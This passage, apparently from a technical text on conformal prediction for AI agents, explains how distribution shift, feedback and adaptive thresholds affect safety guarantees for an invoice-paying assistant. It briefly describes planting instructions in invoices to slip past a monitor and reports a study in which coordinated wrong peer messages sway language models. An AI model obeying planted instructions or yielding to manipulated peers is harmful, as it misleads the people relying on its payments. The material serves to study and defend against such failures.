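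The firm could record new runs with the gate in place and recalibrate, but the new threshold would block different payments and so change the runs again. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same circular dependence in control systems, where a new error bound changes the movements used to compute the next bound. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) notes that every change to the controller's policy breaks exchangeability. Both papers deal with physical systems, not language models, but the problem arises whenever a threshold affects the cases it is meant to control.

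Other people can also react to the assistant's behavior. Suppose suppliers learn that it pays invoices below 500 euros without asking, and a few begin to bill 490 euros for work they never did. The distribution of inputs shifts because small invoices become more common. The relationship between inputs and right answers changes too, because an invoice for 490 euros used to be almost always genuine and is now less likely to be. A monitor can detect the increase in small invoices but not the drop in the share that are genuine.

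*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if decisions based on it influence the outcome it predicts. Operators often treat the result as an ordinary distribution shift and retrain the model. Perdomo and colleagues look for a stable point, where the model fits the outcomes that follow from its own use, and prove conditions under which repeated retraining reaches it. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) applies a similar idea to conformal control of machines that share a space with others. When one machine becomes more cautious, the others change their behaviour, so the old safety margin no longer matches their movements.

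Finally, someone may manipulate the inputs, for example by planting instructions in an invoice. This changes the distribution of inputs if the planted text counts as part of the input, or the distribution of scores given the input if only the bookkeeper's instruction counts. Monitoring may catch crude attempts, but an attacker who knows what the monitor checks can make the text look ordinary. Mouzouni explicitly excludes from the reliability certificate any questions that an adversary chooses after seeing the calibration set, because choosing them this way deliberately breaks exchangeability.

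### How much error a shift can add

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never produce the same case. At a fixed threshold, "a harmful payment goes out" is one such event, so a shift cannot raise its probability by more than this distance. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) includes a proof for any loss between 0 and B:

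expected loss in deployment ≤ expected loss in calibration conditions + B · TV

If the calibration cases are independent draws from one distribution and the new case is drawn independently from another, the expected loss of a threshold set by conformal risk control is at most α + B · TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions.

Suppose disputed invoices make up 10% of cases in calibration and 30% in December, while the mix of cases within each group stays the same. The distance is 0.2. If the wrapper fails on 5% of routine invoices and 25% of disputed ones, its failure rate rises from 7% to 11%. The bound is 27% because it adds the largest possible increase, 20 percentage points, which would occur if the wrapper never failed on routine invoices and always failed on disputed ones.

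Chen and Li give a sharper version for systems that submit or withhold each answer. They replace the distance with the largest increase, at any cutoff, in the share of problems where a wrong answer would pass. This increase is never larger than the distance and is often much smaller, because it excludes changes that do not affect wrong answers.

Angelopoulos and colleagues give a bound for conformal risk control that allows every calibration case to come from a different distribution. However, the bound adds up the distances between the new case and each calibration case instead of averaging them. With 400 calibration cases, each at a distance of only 0.005 from the new one, the permitted increase in loss is 2. The bound is useless here because a loss between 0 and 1 can never be that high.

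### Giving recent cases more weight

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove an averaged bound for coverage and let the operator give less weight to cases that are probably out of date. The operator chooses a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration case in advance, and the new case has a weight of 1. The method divides each weight by the total to get a share:

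w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1)

It then sorts the calibration scores from smallest to largest and adds up their shares until the sum reaches 1−α. The score at that point is the threshold. If the sum never reaches 1−α, every candidate stays in the set. When all weights equal 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

The set then contains the right answer with a probability of at least

1 − α − (w̃₁d₁ + … + w̃ₙdₙ)

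where dᵢ measures how much it matters which of two cases came last. To define it, take the scores of all n+1 cases in order and swap calibration case i with the new case. The total variation distance between the distributions of the original and the swapped sequence is dᵢ. If the cases are exchangeable, swapping two of them changes nothing, so every dᵢ is 0 and the weights cost no coverage. If the cases are merely independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between case i and the new case, because a swap affects two places in the sequence.

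Suppose the payment cases drift slowly, so that neighbouring cases are at most 0.0001 apart. The firm might give the most recent calibration case a weight of 0.99, the one before it 0.99², and so on. Barber and colleagues show that for a drift of at most ε per case and a decay factor ρ, the loss of coverage is at most 2ε/(1−ρ). With ε = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.99, the loss is at most two percentage points.

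Down-weighting old cases reduces the effective sample size used to set the threshold. With 400 calibration cases and a decay factor of 0.99, the weights add up to about 98, including the new case. The lowest certifiable α therefore rises from 1/401, or about 0.25%, to about 1%.

The method adapts slowly to sudden changes. If the distribution changed k cases ago and has been stable since, the loss of coverage is at most ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.99, the bound is still 37 percentage points after 100 new labelled cases and falls below 5 points after about 300.

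Barber and colleagues also tested decaying weights on predictions of electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years. With a target of 90%, coverage was 85.2% with equal weights and 89.0% with decaying weights, which made the prediction intervals about 7% wider. When they shuffled the data to make them exchangeable, both weightings had about 90% coverage.

These weights must not depend on the content of the cases. Methods that weight a past case by how common its input is in deployment can correct for larger shifts, but using them requires knowing how the inputs have changed.

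### Why the distance is rarely known

The bound by Barber and colleagues holds however the cases depend on each other, even when there is feedback. But it helps only if the distances are small, which an operator can seldom check.

One obstacle is the amount of detail in an agent's inputs. If every calibration transcript is dated in June and every deployed one in December, no transcript can come from both distributions. The distance between them is then 1, even though the date may not affect the right payment. Prinster and colleagues say that such quantities are difficult to evaluate in high dimensions, and that this has limited the practical use of conformal methods under distribution shift.

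Barber and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing scores instead of whole cases. A score is a single number, so changes that the model ignores don't affect it. But coverage depends on the scores of the right answers, which are unknown in deployment until someone labels the cases. If the firm labels 100 December invoices, it can compute a new threshold directly from them and no longer needs the distance.

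With feedback, the distance also depends on the threshold, because a stricter gate changes what the assistant tries next. A distance measured under one threshold may therefore be wrong for another. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), on safety limits for agents that use tools, warns that changes in the agent's state within a single run can invalidate a per-step guarantee.

The added term is a particular problem for strict targets. A distance of 0.05 raises a 20% limit to 25%, but a 1% limit to 6%. Barber and colleagues argue that a rough idea of the shift, such as knowing that cases change gradually, is often enough to choose sensible weights. This justifies giving recent cases more weight, but an operator still won't know what coverage to expect. If the new cases don't resemble the old ones at all, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

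### Models that change their answers under peer pressure

In a debate between language models, each model reads the others' answers before giving its own. In a September preprint, *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) tested what happens in such debates when the conformal threshold is set using answers that models gave alone. They used four open models from 2024 (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B) and two multiple-choice datasets, ARC-Challenge on school science and TruthfulQA on common misconceptions.

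With one minus the model's probability as the score, Hu and Su calibrated one shared threshold on the models' solo answers and then showed the models the same questions with six short messages from invented peers. In one condition, all six peers gave the same wrong answer. The results are averages over three runs with different messages, in per cent:

| Condition | Coverage at α = 0.10 | Coverage at α = 0.05 |
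|---|---|---|
| No peers | 90.0 | 95.0 |
| All peers wrong | 73.9 | 86.4 |
| Peers disagree | 94.2 | 98.9 |
| All peers right | 94.1 | 99.8 |

Coverage fell only when all the peers agreed on a wrong answer, by 16.1 points at α = 0.10 and 8.6 points at α = 0.05. It did not fall at α = 0.01, but only because the threshold was so loose that the sets contained nearly every option. In broader tests with six models and seven types of task, coverage at α = 0.10 fell further, to 69.8%.

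Hu and Su show that the loss of coverage equals the share of cases that leave coverage minus the share that enter it. In one of the three runs, the right answer left the prediction set in 19.8% of cases and entered it in 3.2%, a net loss of 16.6 points. The preprint calls the 19.8% a share of the covered cases, but the subtraction works only if it is a share of all cases. By the total variation bound, the total variation distance between the two score distributions in that run was at least 0.166.

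The shared threshold distorts the comparison between models. At α = 0.10, it kept any option with a probability of at least 0.04%. Llama rarely assigned the right answer a lower probability than that, so its coverage stayed at 99.3% under pressure. With a separate threshold for each model, coverage under pressure was 61% for Qwen, 72% for Llama, 74% for Mistral and 90% for Gemma. At α = 0.05, separate thresholds raised coverage to about 90% for Qwen and 88% for Mistral, which means the shared threshold caused much of the coverage loss at that level.

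A model's confidence when it answered alone did not predict how well it would resist peers who were wrong. Without peers, Qwen and Gemma both gave the right answer an average probability of about 0.76. When all the peers were wrong, this fell by 0.75 for Qwen but only by 0.15 for Gemma. An operator therefore has to test a model with peers who disagree to find out how vulnerable it is. Models' switching rates in such a test ranked their vulnerability fairly well, even when the test used a different type of task, although six models are too few to be sure.

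### What counts as the input

Hu and Su call this effect a score-mechanism shift. The distribution of inputs stays the same, but the distribution of the score given the input changes because the context has changed. In their experiment, the input is the question and the context is the peers' messages.

Reweighting the calibration cases does not correct for such a shift. The weight of a calibration case depends on how much more common its input is in deployment than in calibration. Here each question is equally common in both, so every weight is 1 and the threshold does not change.

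The model reads the peers' messages along with the question, so Hu and Su accept that the messages are part of the input and that the experiment is an ordinary change in inputs. Reweighting is the standard remedy for such a change, but they argue that it needs a fixed distribution of messages in deployment. No such distribution exists when an attacker writes the messages, because the attacker can change them after seeing any estimate the defender makes.

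This reply is convincing when the peer messages come from an attacker, but not when they come from honest peers, whose mistakes may follow a stable pattern. Even then, reweighting would fail in this experiment because the solo calibration cases contain no peer messages, and no weight can make up for a kind of input that never occurs in them. An operator with honest peers can instead calibrate on recorded debates, which will include some in which all the peers were wrong.

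Hu and Su tested calibrating on answers given under pressure, using a system that averages the four models' probabilities. This restored coverage to 90.0%, but it lowered the minimum probability for keeping an option from 0.103 to 0.009, and the average prediction set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options.

After the repair, the system narrowed the choice to one option and acted alone in 3.6% of cases. Hu and Su compare this with 44.6% for the original threshold without peers. But pressure had already reduced the share to 9.2% with the original threshold, so the repair accounts for only a small part of the drop. The larger practical problem is that the operator must know in advance that the models will be under pressure, and what kind.

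Escalation rules can fail in the same way as coverage, because a shift in the scores can leave a wrong answer as the only option. Hu and Su's figures suggest that a loss of coverage can have a visible signal, although they describe it as having none. If every case had been under pressure, the share that the system escalated would have risen from about 55% to 91%, which an operator would notice without any labels. But a rise in escalations does not show whether coverage has fallen, and a shift that affects only a few cases would barely change the rate.

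## Reweighting old data and limiting how far a new policy may move

The firm can still use invoices that the bookkeeper labelled in spring to support a guarantee in December if it knows how much more or less common each kind of invoice has become. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues proposed in 2019, weights each calibration case in proportion to that change. It is designed for covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the right answers and the model's scores for any given input stay the same.

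The weight of a case with input x is its likelihood ratio:

r(x) = probability of x in deployment / probability of x in calibration

Calibration case i receives the share r(xᵢ) / (r(x₁) + … + r(xₙ) + r(x)), where x is the new input. The remaining share goes to the new case, whose unknown score is treated as infinite. The method then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and adds up their shares until they reach 1−α. Barber and colleagues do the same with weights fixed in advance.

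Suppose again that disputed invoices rise from 10% of cases in calibration to 30% in December. A routine case then has a weight of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, and a disputed one 0.3/0.1 = 3. Of the 400 calibration cases, 360 are routine and 40 are disputed. With α = 0.15, the unweighted threshold was 0.72, which misses the right action in 59 of the 400 cases. If 35 of those 59 are routine and 24 are disputed, the same threshold will miss the right action in about 25% of December cases.

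Now suppose that 19 routine and 14 disputed cases score above 0.84. Their weights add up to 56.8. If the new invoice is disputed, it adds another 3, which makes 59.8 out of a total of 403, or 14.8%, just within the 15% limit. If the case that scores exactly 0.84 is disputed, any lower threshold would miss it too and raise the share to 15.6%, so the new threshold is 0.84. The threshold is the same if the new invoice is routine. The assistant now keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.16, instead of 0.28, and asks more often.

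The rank argument still works because each case's share of the total weight is the probability that it is the new one. Under exchangeability, if we know the 401 cases but not their order, each is equally likely to be the new one. In December, a disputed case is almost four times as likely to be the new one as a routine case, so it gets almost four times the weight.

Reweighting reduces the amount of evidence. What remains is commonly measured by the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 277 instead of 400. With a more extreme shift, the method can fail to give a useful result. If invoices in foreign currency made up two of the 400 calibration cases but half of December's, each would have a weight of 100. A new one would then hold 100/500, or 20%, of the total weight. The calibration cases would hold only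 the remaining 80%, so no threshold could reach 85% and every candidate would stay in the set.

### Estimating the ratio for prompts

A firm can count two kinds of invoice but not how often each possible prompt occurs, so people usually estimate the ratios with a classifier that tells old inputs from new ones, as Ai and Ren do. According to *KMM-CP* (2026), the resulting weights can vary wildly when old and new inputs overlap little. *KMM-CP* instead uses kernel mean matching, which picks weights directly so that the weighted old inputs resemble the new ones on average.

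*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DS-CP, which turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that places prompts with similar meanings close together. A classifier on these embeddings estimates the ratios. However, a new prompt can look so unusual that its own weight is far larger than all the others, and the set again contains everything. DS-CP therefore replaces the new prompt's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set, which also gives every prompt in a batch the same threshold.

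This substitution gives up the exact guarantee. Coverage is at least 1−α minus a gap, and the gap is small if calibration prompts with high weights have nearly the same score distribution as the new prompt. The embedding has to preserve whatever makes a prompt difficult. If it places "pay Meyer" next to "don't pay Meyer", and the model handles the second much worse, the problem won't show up in the weights.

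Lin and colleagues tested DS-CP on multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs. They used 16 older open models, such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and aimed for 90% coverage. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model fell well short of that target on some pairs, and several fell short on more than half. DS-CP raised every model's median coverage, with the largest gains where the shortfall had been worst, but it made the prediction sets modestly larger and left some pairs below 90%. It also needs a batch of unlabelled prompts from the new subject before it can set a threshold.

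*CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the filter that deletes doubtful claims from an answer to a stream of prompts whose mix keeps changing. Labels exist only for the original calibration set, since nobody checks the answers after deployment. CoFact keeps several estimators of the likelihood ratio over different stretches of time, combines them, and computes a new weighted threshold as each prompt arrives.

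With the true ratios, the chance that a false claim survives would be at most α in every round. With estimated ratios, Hu and colleagues bound only the difference between α and the average failure rate over all rounds. The bound tends to zero as both the number of rounds and the number of calibration cases grow. A failure rate that averages 10% over ten weeks could still be 28% in one week and 8% in the other nine. Hu and colleagues report that, on medical questions, biographies and a new collection of real user prompts, CoFact kept to its targets better than methods that assume exchangeability.

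CoFact assumes the ratio has an upper limit, so every kind of prompt in the stream must have had some chance of appearing in calibration. Like weighted conformal prediction in general, it can't correct for a change in the labels for a given prompt and answer.

### When earlier data determine the next input

These methods assume that new inputs do not depend on the calibration data. An agent that learns from its results breaks this assumption. In protein design, for example, a model trained on laboratory measurements proposes the next protein to measure, so the proposal depends on the earlier measurements. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues named this feedback covariate shift in 2022. The outcome for a given input stays the same, because a protein's properties do not depend on why it was chosen.

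To find how likely it is that case i was the new one, the operator supposes that it came last and that the model learned from all the others, including the actual new case. The weight of case i therefore changes to the probability that this model would have proposed it, divided by its probability in the original data. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022) uses weights of this form to guide a search for better designs. In one of its tests, estimated ratios gave almost the same coverage as exact ones.

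Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, take this reasoning to its limit. They prove that conformal prediction can reach its target coverage for any joint distribution of the data that has a density f. The weight of case i is the probability that it came last, given all n+1 cases without their order:

wᵢ = (sum of f over all orders in which case i is last) / (sum of f over all orders)

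Three cases a, b and c can occur in six orders. If the two orders that end in c have relative probabilities of 4 and 2, and the other four have relative probabilities of 1 each, then c gets a weight of 6/10 and a and b get 2/10 each. The weighted threshold is computed from these weights as before, and the calculation does not require exchangeability.

The general formula is impractical for two reasons. With 400 calibration cases, there are too many orders to compute, since their number has 872 digits. The operator would also have to know f, and anyone who knew the full joint distribution could calculate the probability of each answer directly and hardly need conformal prediction.

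The calculation becomes feasible when most of f cancels. Under exchangeability, all orders are equally likely, so every weight is 1/(n+1). If the cases are independent and only the inputs shift, the weights reduce to the likelihood ratios above. If an agent chooses its inputs step by step from earlier results, every order still pairs the same inputs with the same outcomes. The unknown outcome probabilities then cancel, leaving the agent's own selection probabilities, which its operator can know. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues derive practical algorithms for this case. In simulated protein design and active learning, where a model chooses which examples to have labelled, the algorithms kept their coverage when existing methods lost it.

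### Capping the change from a safe policy

The methods above adapt the prediction sets to whatever policy the agent follows, where a policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. An operator with a new version of an agent must also decide how much of the new behaviour to allow. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster and colleagues do this by calibrating how far the new policy may move from the old one.

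They start with a safe policy π₀, whose expected loss is at most α, and an optimised policy π₁ whose risk is unknown. Nobody knows in advance how the world will respond to an action. But the operator does know how likely each policy is to take it, and data from the safe policy can therefore stand in for data from the new one. The capped policy is

π^β(a|x) proportional to min(π₁(a|x), β · π₀(a|x))

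Before rescaling, an action's probability is thus at most β times its probability under the safe policy. A very small β gives the safe policy, and a very large one gives the new policy.

Suppose the old payment assistant has handled 1,000 invoices for more than the original order. It asked the bookkeeper 700 times, paid the ordered amount 280 times (3 of them harmful) and paid the invoiced amount 20 times (8 harmful). A new version would ask in 10% of such cases, pay the ordered amount in 60% and the invoiced amount in 30%. The ratios of new to old probability for these actions are 0.14, 2.1 and 15, respectively. The table shows, as percentages, the effects of capping these ratios at different values.

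| Cap β | Ask | Pay ordered amount | Pay invoiced amount | Estimated harm | With allowance for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70.0 | 28.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 14.3 | 80.0 | 5.7 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| 3.5 | 13.0 | 77.9 | 9.1 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 12.8 | 76.9 | 10.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| 15 | 10.0 | 60.0 | 30.0 | 12.6 | 13.9 |

The estimated harm weights each past action by its probability under the capped policy divided by its probability under the old one. The last column adds an imaginary next case with the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss, the same precaution as the extra term in conformal risk control. With α = 0.05 and caps increasing in steps of 0.5, the search accepts a cap of 3.5 and stops at 4. The new assistant may then ask much less often than the old one, but it pays the invoiced amount in 9% of these cases instead of 30%.

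The operator can use rejection sampling to draw actions from the capped policy. The new version drafts an action, and the wrapper always accepts it if the action's ratio is at most β. Otherwise, the wrapper accepts it with probability β divided by the ratio. At β = 3.5, the wrapper accepts every draft that asks or pays the ordered amount, but only 3.5/15, or 23%, of those that pay the invoiced amount. After a rejection, the assistant drafts again. It needs about 1.3 drafts per action, and the operator doesn't have to retrain it or add up the probabilities of all possible actions. When β is small, the wrapper would reject most drafts from the new policy, so it is more efficient to draft from the safe policy and adjust the acceptance probabilities to match.

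### Searching from the safe side

Estimating the risk of every cap and choosing the loosest one that looks safe favours caps whose risk the data happen to understate. Suppose 20 candidate policies all have a true risk of 6%, and independent estimates of their risks have a standard error of one percentage point. Each estimate is right on average, but the chance that at least one falls below 5% is about 97%. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse.

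Conformal risk control avoids the curse when the loss is monotone, but here it isn't. The cap changes how often the agent makes a given payment, not whether that payment is harmful. As the cap is loosened, the overall risk can fall before it rises, for example if the new version has stopped making one of the old version's mistakes but started making another. The usual search starts at the aggressive end, so a chance dip in the estimated risk can then stop it too soon.

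Prinster and colleagues search in the other direction, starting at the smallest cap and raising it step by step until one fails. Every cap below the chosen one must therefore have passed. A lucky estimate at a much larger cap no longer matters because the search stops before reaching it.

The direction alone isn't enough for a guarantee, as they show with a small counterexample for losses that depend directly on a setting. There are three cases, the target is an average loss of 10%, and the largest possible loss is 15%. The losses, in per cent, are:

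| Setting | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boldest | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Second | 7.5 | 15 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Safest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any two of the three cases can serve for calibration, with the third as the new case. A setting passes if the two calibration losses add up to at most 15%, because adding 15% for the unknown case then gives an average of at most 10%. If case 1 is new, every setting passes and the search ends at the boldest, where case 1 loses 15%. If case 2 is new, the search stops before the boldest setting and keeps the second, where case 2 loses 15%. If case 3 is new, the search keeps the third setting, where case 3 loses 15%. The average loss on the new case is therefore 15%, one and a half times the target.

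The example works because exchanging a single case moves the chosen setting a long way. The theorem for policy control therefore measures this instability. Let ε be the average relative change in the chosen cap when one case replaces another. The expected loss is then at most

α + max(α, B−α) · ε

where B is again the largest possible loss. With B = 1, α = 0.05 and a cap that moves by 1% on average, the bound is just under 6%. With α = 0.01, the same instability nearly doubles the bound, to 1.99%.

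A stable setting helps only if small changes to it have small effects. For a general non-monotone loss, Prinster and colleagues have to assume that the environment has this property. With the capped policy, the property follows from the construction, because raising β by 1% changes the probability of any action by at most about 1%.

The allowance for instability in Angelopoulos's *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* depends on what happens when one case is removed rather than replaced. The method applies to losses that depend directly on a setting, such as a confidence cutoff. For a single cutoff, Prinster and colleagues' search is always at least as cautious as Angelopoulos's method, but it generally needs a weaker stability condition. Of the two methods, only Prinster and colleagues' covers the choice of a policy.

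The policy theorem assumes exact weights. After several policy updates, computing these weights again requires summing over orderings of the data. In practice, Prinster and colleagues treat all past policies as one mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples, so their experiments test an approximation that the theorem doesn't strictly cover.

### Medical answers, active learning and artificial molecules

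The first experiment tests the cautious search on medical answers by GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, and involves no policies. Another model had split the answers into claims. The loss was the share of false claims among those left after filtering, which is not monotone. Over 25 random splits of the data, this share stayed at or below the target for every α. The filter also kept at least as many true claims as Learn Then Test and the older fix for non-monotone losses, often many more.

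The older fix makes each case's loss monotone before averaging, whereas the cautious search in effect averages first. Averaging first gives a lower number when different cases have their worst losses at different settings.

In the active-learning experiment, a regression model chose its own training examples from data on robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare use. The examples it was most uncertain about often violated an artificial constraint. With α = 0.2, policy control held the violation rate at the target while the prediction error still fell. In some cases the error ended lower than it did without control.

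The third experiment simulated the design of biological molecules. A small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols from an alphabet of 32, and a synthetic function scored them and ruled some out as infeasible. Without control, over 80% of the proposals soon became infeasible. Policy control held this rate to the chosen limit α. With α above 0.6, the best designs were slightly better than without control, probably because fewer attempts went to infeasible sequences.

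A limit of 60% makes sense when a failure wastes one evaluation, but we can infer little from it about limits of 1% on harmful payments. Another test, on a two-dimensional search problem, used α = 0.4. None of the experiments included an agent that takes many steps with tools, and the only language model used as a policy was tiny by current standards.

### What happens over a thousand tokens

Policy control could in principle treat an agent's whole run as one action, just as run-level calibration treats it as one case. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of the agent's choices and the tools' responses. If the tools still respond to the same calls in the same way, their probabilities cancel, and the run's likelihood ratio is the product of the ratios for the agent's choice at each step.

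The probability ratio for a whole run is the product of its per-token ratios, so small differences compound quickly. If the new model gives each token a probability 1.01 times as high as the old one did, the ratio over 1,000 tokens is about 21,000. To keep that ratio below 10, the average factor per token would have to stay below 1.0023.

Real ratios fall both above and below 1, but the weights of whole runs are still very uneven. If the ratios typically differ from 1 by about 10% per token, independently, the effective sample size falls to roughly 0.005% of the actual one. A million recorded runs would then be about as informative as 45 equally weighted runs.

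A cap also raises the minimum number of labels. If the next run can have ten times the weight of the average calibration run, a 1% limit requires about 990 calibration runs with no harmful ones, compared with 99 in ordinary conformal risk control. Using whole actions instead of tokens leaves fewer ratios to multiply, but 20 actions with a ratio of 1.2 each still give a product of about 38.

The operator also needs the probabilities themselves, which many commercial models don't return. If a model reasons before it acts, the probability of a tool call is hard to compute because it is a sum over the countless chains of thought that could lead to that call. The operator can estimate the ratio instead, but Prinster and colleagues note that estimation error removes the guarantee.

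Rejection sampling also has a limit on long runs, because the wrapper can discard a draft payment but not a run in which the assistant has already sent three payments and an email. The wrapper would have to judge each action before the assistant takes it, or try out whole runs in a simulator.

Finally, Prinster and colleagues assume that the distribution of contexts the agent faces stays fixed. If it shifts, they recommend recalibrating or accepting some loss of control. Policy control therefore suits single decisions with a few well-defined options, such as how to handle the overcharged invoice, far better than open-ended runs.

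### When others react to the new controller

The likelihood ratio corrects only for the agent's own change of behaviour. If other machines or people respond to that change, the old data no longer show what a given action leads to, and new data are needed. *Who Moved My Distribution?* and *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* collect new data in rounds. In each round, a controller runs with its current safety margin, records how the others behave, and computes a new margin from the results.

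Whether repeated recalibration settles down depends on how strongly the others react. For example, a warehouse robot might keep a margin of m metres, and its neighbours might react so that it needs a margin of 0.5 + 0.4m. Starting from 0.5 metres, recalibration gives 0.70, 0.78 and 0.81, and the margin approaches 0.83, where the robot keeps exactly the margin it needs. If it needed 0.5 + 1.2m instead, recalibration would give 1.1, 1.8 and 2.7 metres, and the margin would grow without limit.

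The general requirement is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much one quantity can change when another does. The rounds converge if changing the margin by one unit always changes the needed margin by less than one unit. Perdomo and colleagues' result on repeated retraining similarly requires that the data not change too much when the model does.

The robot's margin is too small until it settles. In the second round, it is 0.70 metres when the robot needs 0.78. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* guards against this by enlarging the margin before each change to cover the largest reaction the others could have. In the warehouse, the first calibration gives 0.70 metres, and the robot adds 0.4 times the planned increase over its old margin of 0.5 metres. A new margin of 0.83 metres satisfies this rule, and the robot adopts it in a single step. But the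 engineers have to know the factor of 0.4, or a safe upper limit for it, before they see how the others react.

Engineers can sometimes derive such a limit for robots from speeds and braking distances. There is no comparable limit for suppliers who bill 490 euros because the assistant pays anything below 500 without asking. If the firm lowers the cutoff to 400, they may bill 390, and each new threshold will be based on behaviour they have already given up. Each round also needs new labelled cases, at least 990 over ten rounds with a 1% limit on harmful payments. During each round, the firm relies on a threshold that may already be out of date.

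## Adjusting the threshold during deployment

If the firm recalibrates only between rounds, it uses an outdated threshold for part of each round. It can instead adjust the threshold after every decision. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) proposed a rule that makes the wrapper more cautious after each error and slightly less cautious after each success.

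The firm still tolerates an error rate α, but it now computes the threshold from a working level α_t, which changes with each decision t. A lower working level gives a higher threshold and a larger prediction set. Let err_t be 1 if the set misses the right action at step t, and 0 otherwise. The update is

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

where γ is a step size. With α = 0.10, one error lowers the working level nine times as much as one success raises it. The level therefore stays in place on average only if one decision in ten is an error.

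Suppose the firm tolerates errors in 20% of cases and sets γ to 0.1. A success then adds 0.02 to the working level and an error subtracts 0.08. For simplicity, assume the calibration scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the threshold is 1 − α_t. In this invented sequence, harder instructions start arriving at step 3.

| Step | Working level | Threshold | Score of the right action | Result |
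|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.35 | kept |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.60 | kept |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.81 | missed |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.88 | missed |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.90 | kept |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.93 | missed |
| 7 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.95 | kept |
| 8 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.70 | kept |
| 9 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.91 | kept |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.40 | kept |

The wrapper misses the right action three times in ten, whereas a fixed threshold of 0.80 would have missed it six times. Three errors is still more than the firm tolerates, and all three occur within four steps of the change.

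### Why the long-run error rate approaches α

Adding up the updates over T steps gives

α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ(αT − number of errors)

If the error rate stayed away from α, the working level would drift further and further in one direction. It can't, because below 0 the set contains every candidate, so the wrapper makes no error and the level rises again. Above 1 the set is empty, so every step is an error and the level falls. A single update moves the level by less than γ, so it always stays between −γ and 1+γ. Gibbs and Candès conclude that

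|error rate − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1−α_1) + γ) / (γT)

They used γ = 0.005 in their experiments. With α_1 = α = 0.10, the right side is then 181/T, but it is that large only to cover the case of too few errors. For too many errors, the equation gives a tighter limit. The number of errors can exceed 10% of decisions by at most α_1/γ + 1 = 21, however long the stream. After 1,000 decisions, the error rate is therefore at most 12.1%.

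This argument doesn't involve probability, so the bound holds even if the instructions drift, change suddenly, depend on the agent's earlier actions or come from an attacker. It therefore holds under feedback shift, which undermines most of the earlier methods.

However, a wrapper can meet the bound with useless sets. If the firm chose γ = 10 and α = 0.10, the working level would jump so far that at least eight of every ten sets would contain every candidate. The error rate would still be exactly 10% over each full cycle. Gibbs and Candès recommend larger steps when the data shift more, but warn that large steps make the sets swing between too big and too small. *AdaptNC* (2026), a preprint on robots, reports that adapting only the threshold makes prediction regions very large after a structural change, so it also adapts the score.

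Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on daily stock volatility with a 90% coverage target. With a fixed working level, coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae fell far below the target during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive rule kept coverage, averaged over two years, close to the target.

### What the firm gives up

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because coverage holds only on average over the stream. The guarantee doesn't apply to any particular payment, and errors can cluster. For example, if every right action suddenly scored higher than all the stored calibration scores, a wrapper with γ = 0.005 and a working level of 0.10 would make 23 errors in a row before its sets contained every candidate.

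The cluster of errors is longer when it follows a period without errors. After 200 easy decisions with no errors, the working level has risen to 0.20, and the same change causes 45 errors in a row. The error rate over all 245 decisions is about 18%, which is within the bound, but the bound does not protect the 45 suppliers affected by those errors.

A related rule moves the threshold itself instead of the working level. Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, show that its error rate over any W consecutive steps is at most

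α + (B + η) / (ηW)

where B is the largest possible score and η the step size. With B = 1 and η = 0.05, the rate over any 100 steps can be up to 21 points above α, and over any 2,000 steps about one point.

The firm must also learn the outcome of each decision, which Huang and colleagues describe as a tacit assumption of their method. The firm learns the right action from the bookkeeper's answer when the assistant asks her, but if the assistant pays without asking, the payment may go unchecked, and an overpaid supplier may not report the mistake. If the firm discovers only half of the wrong payments and counts the rest as successes, the rule keeps the discovered error rate near α, so the true error rate is near 2α.

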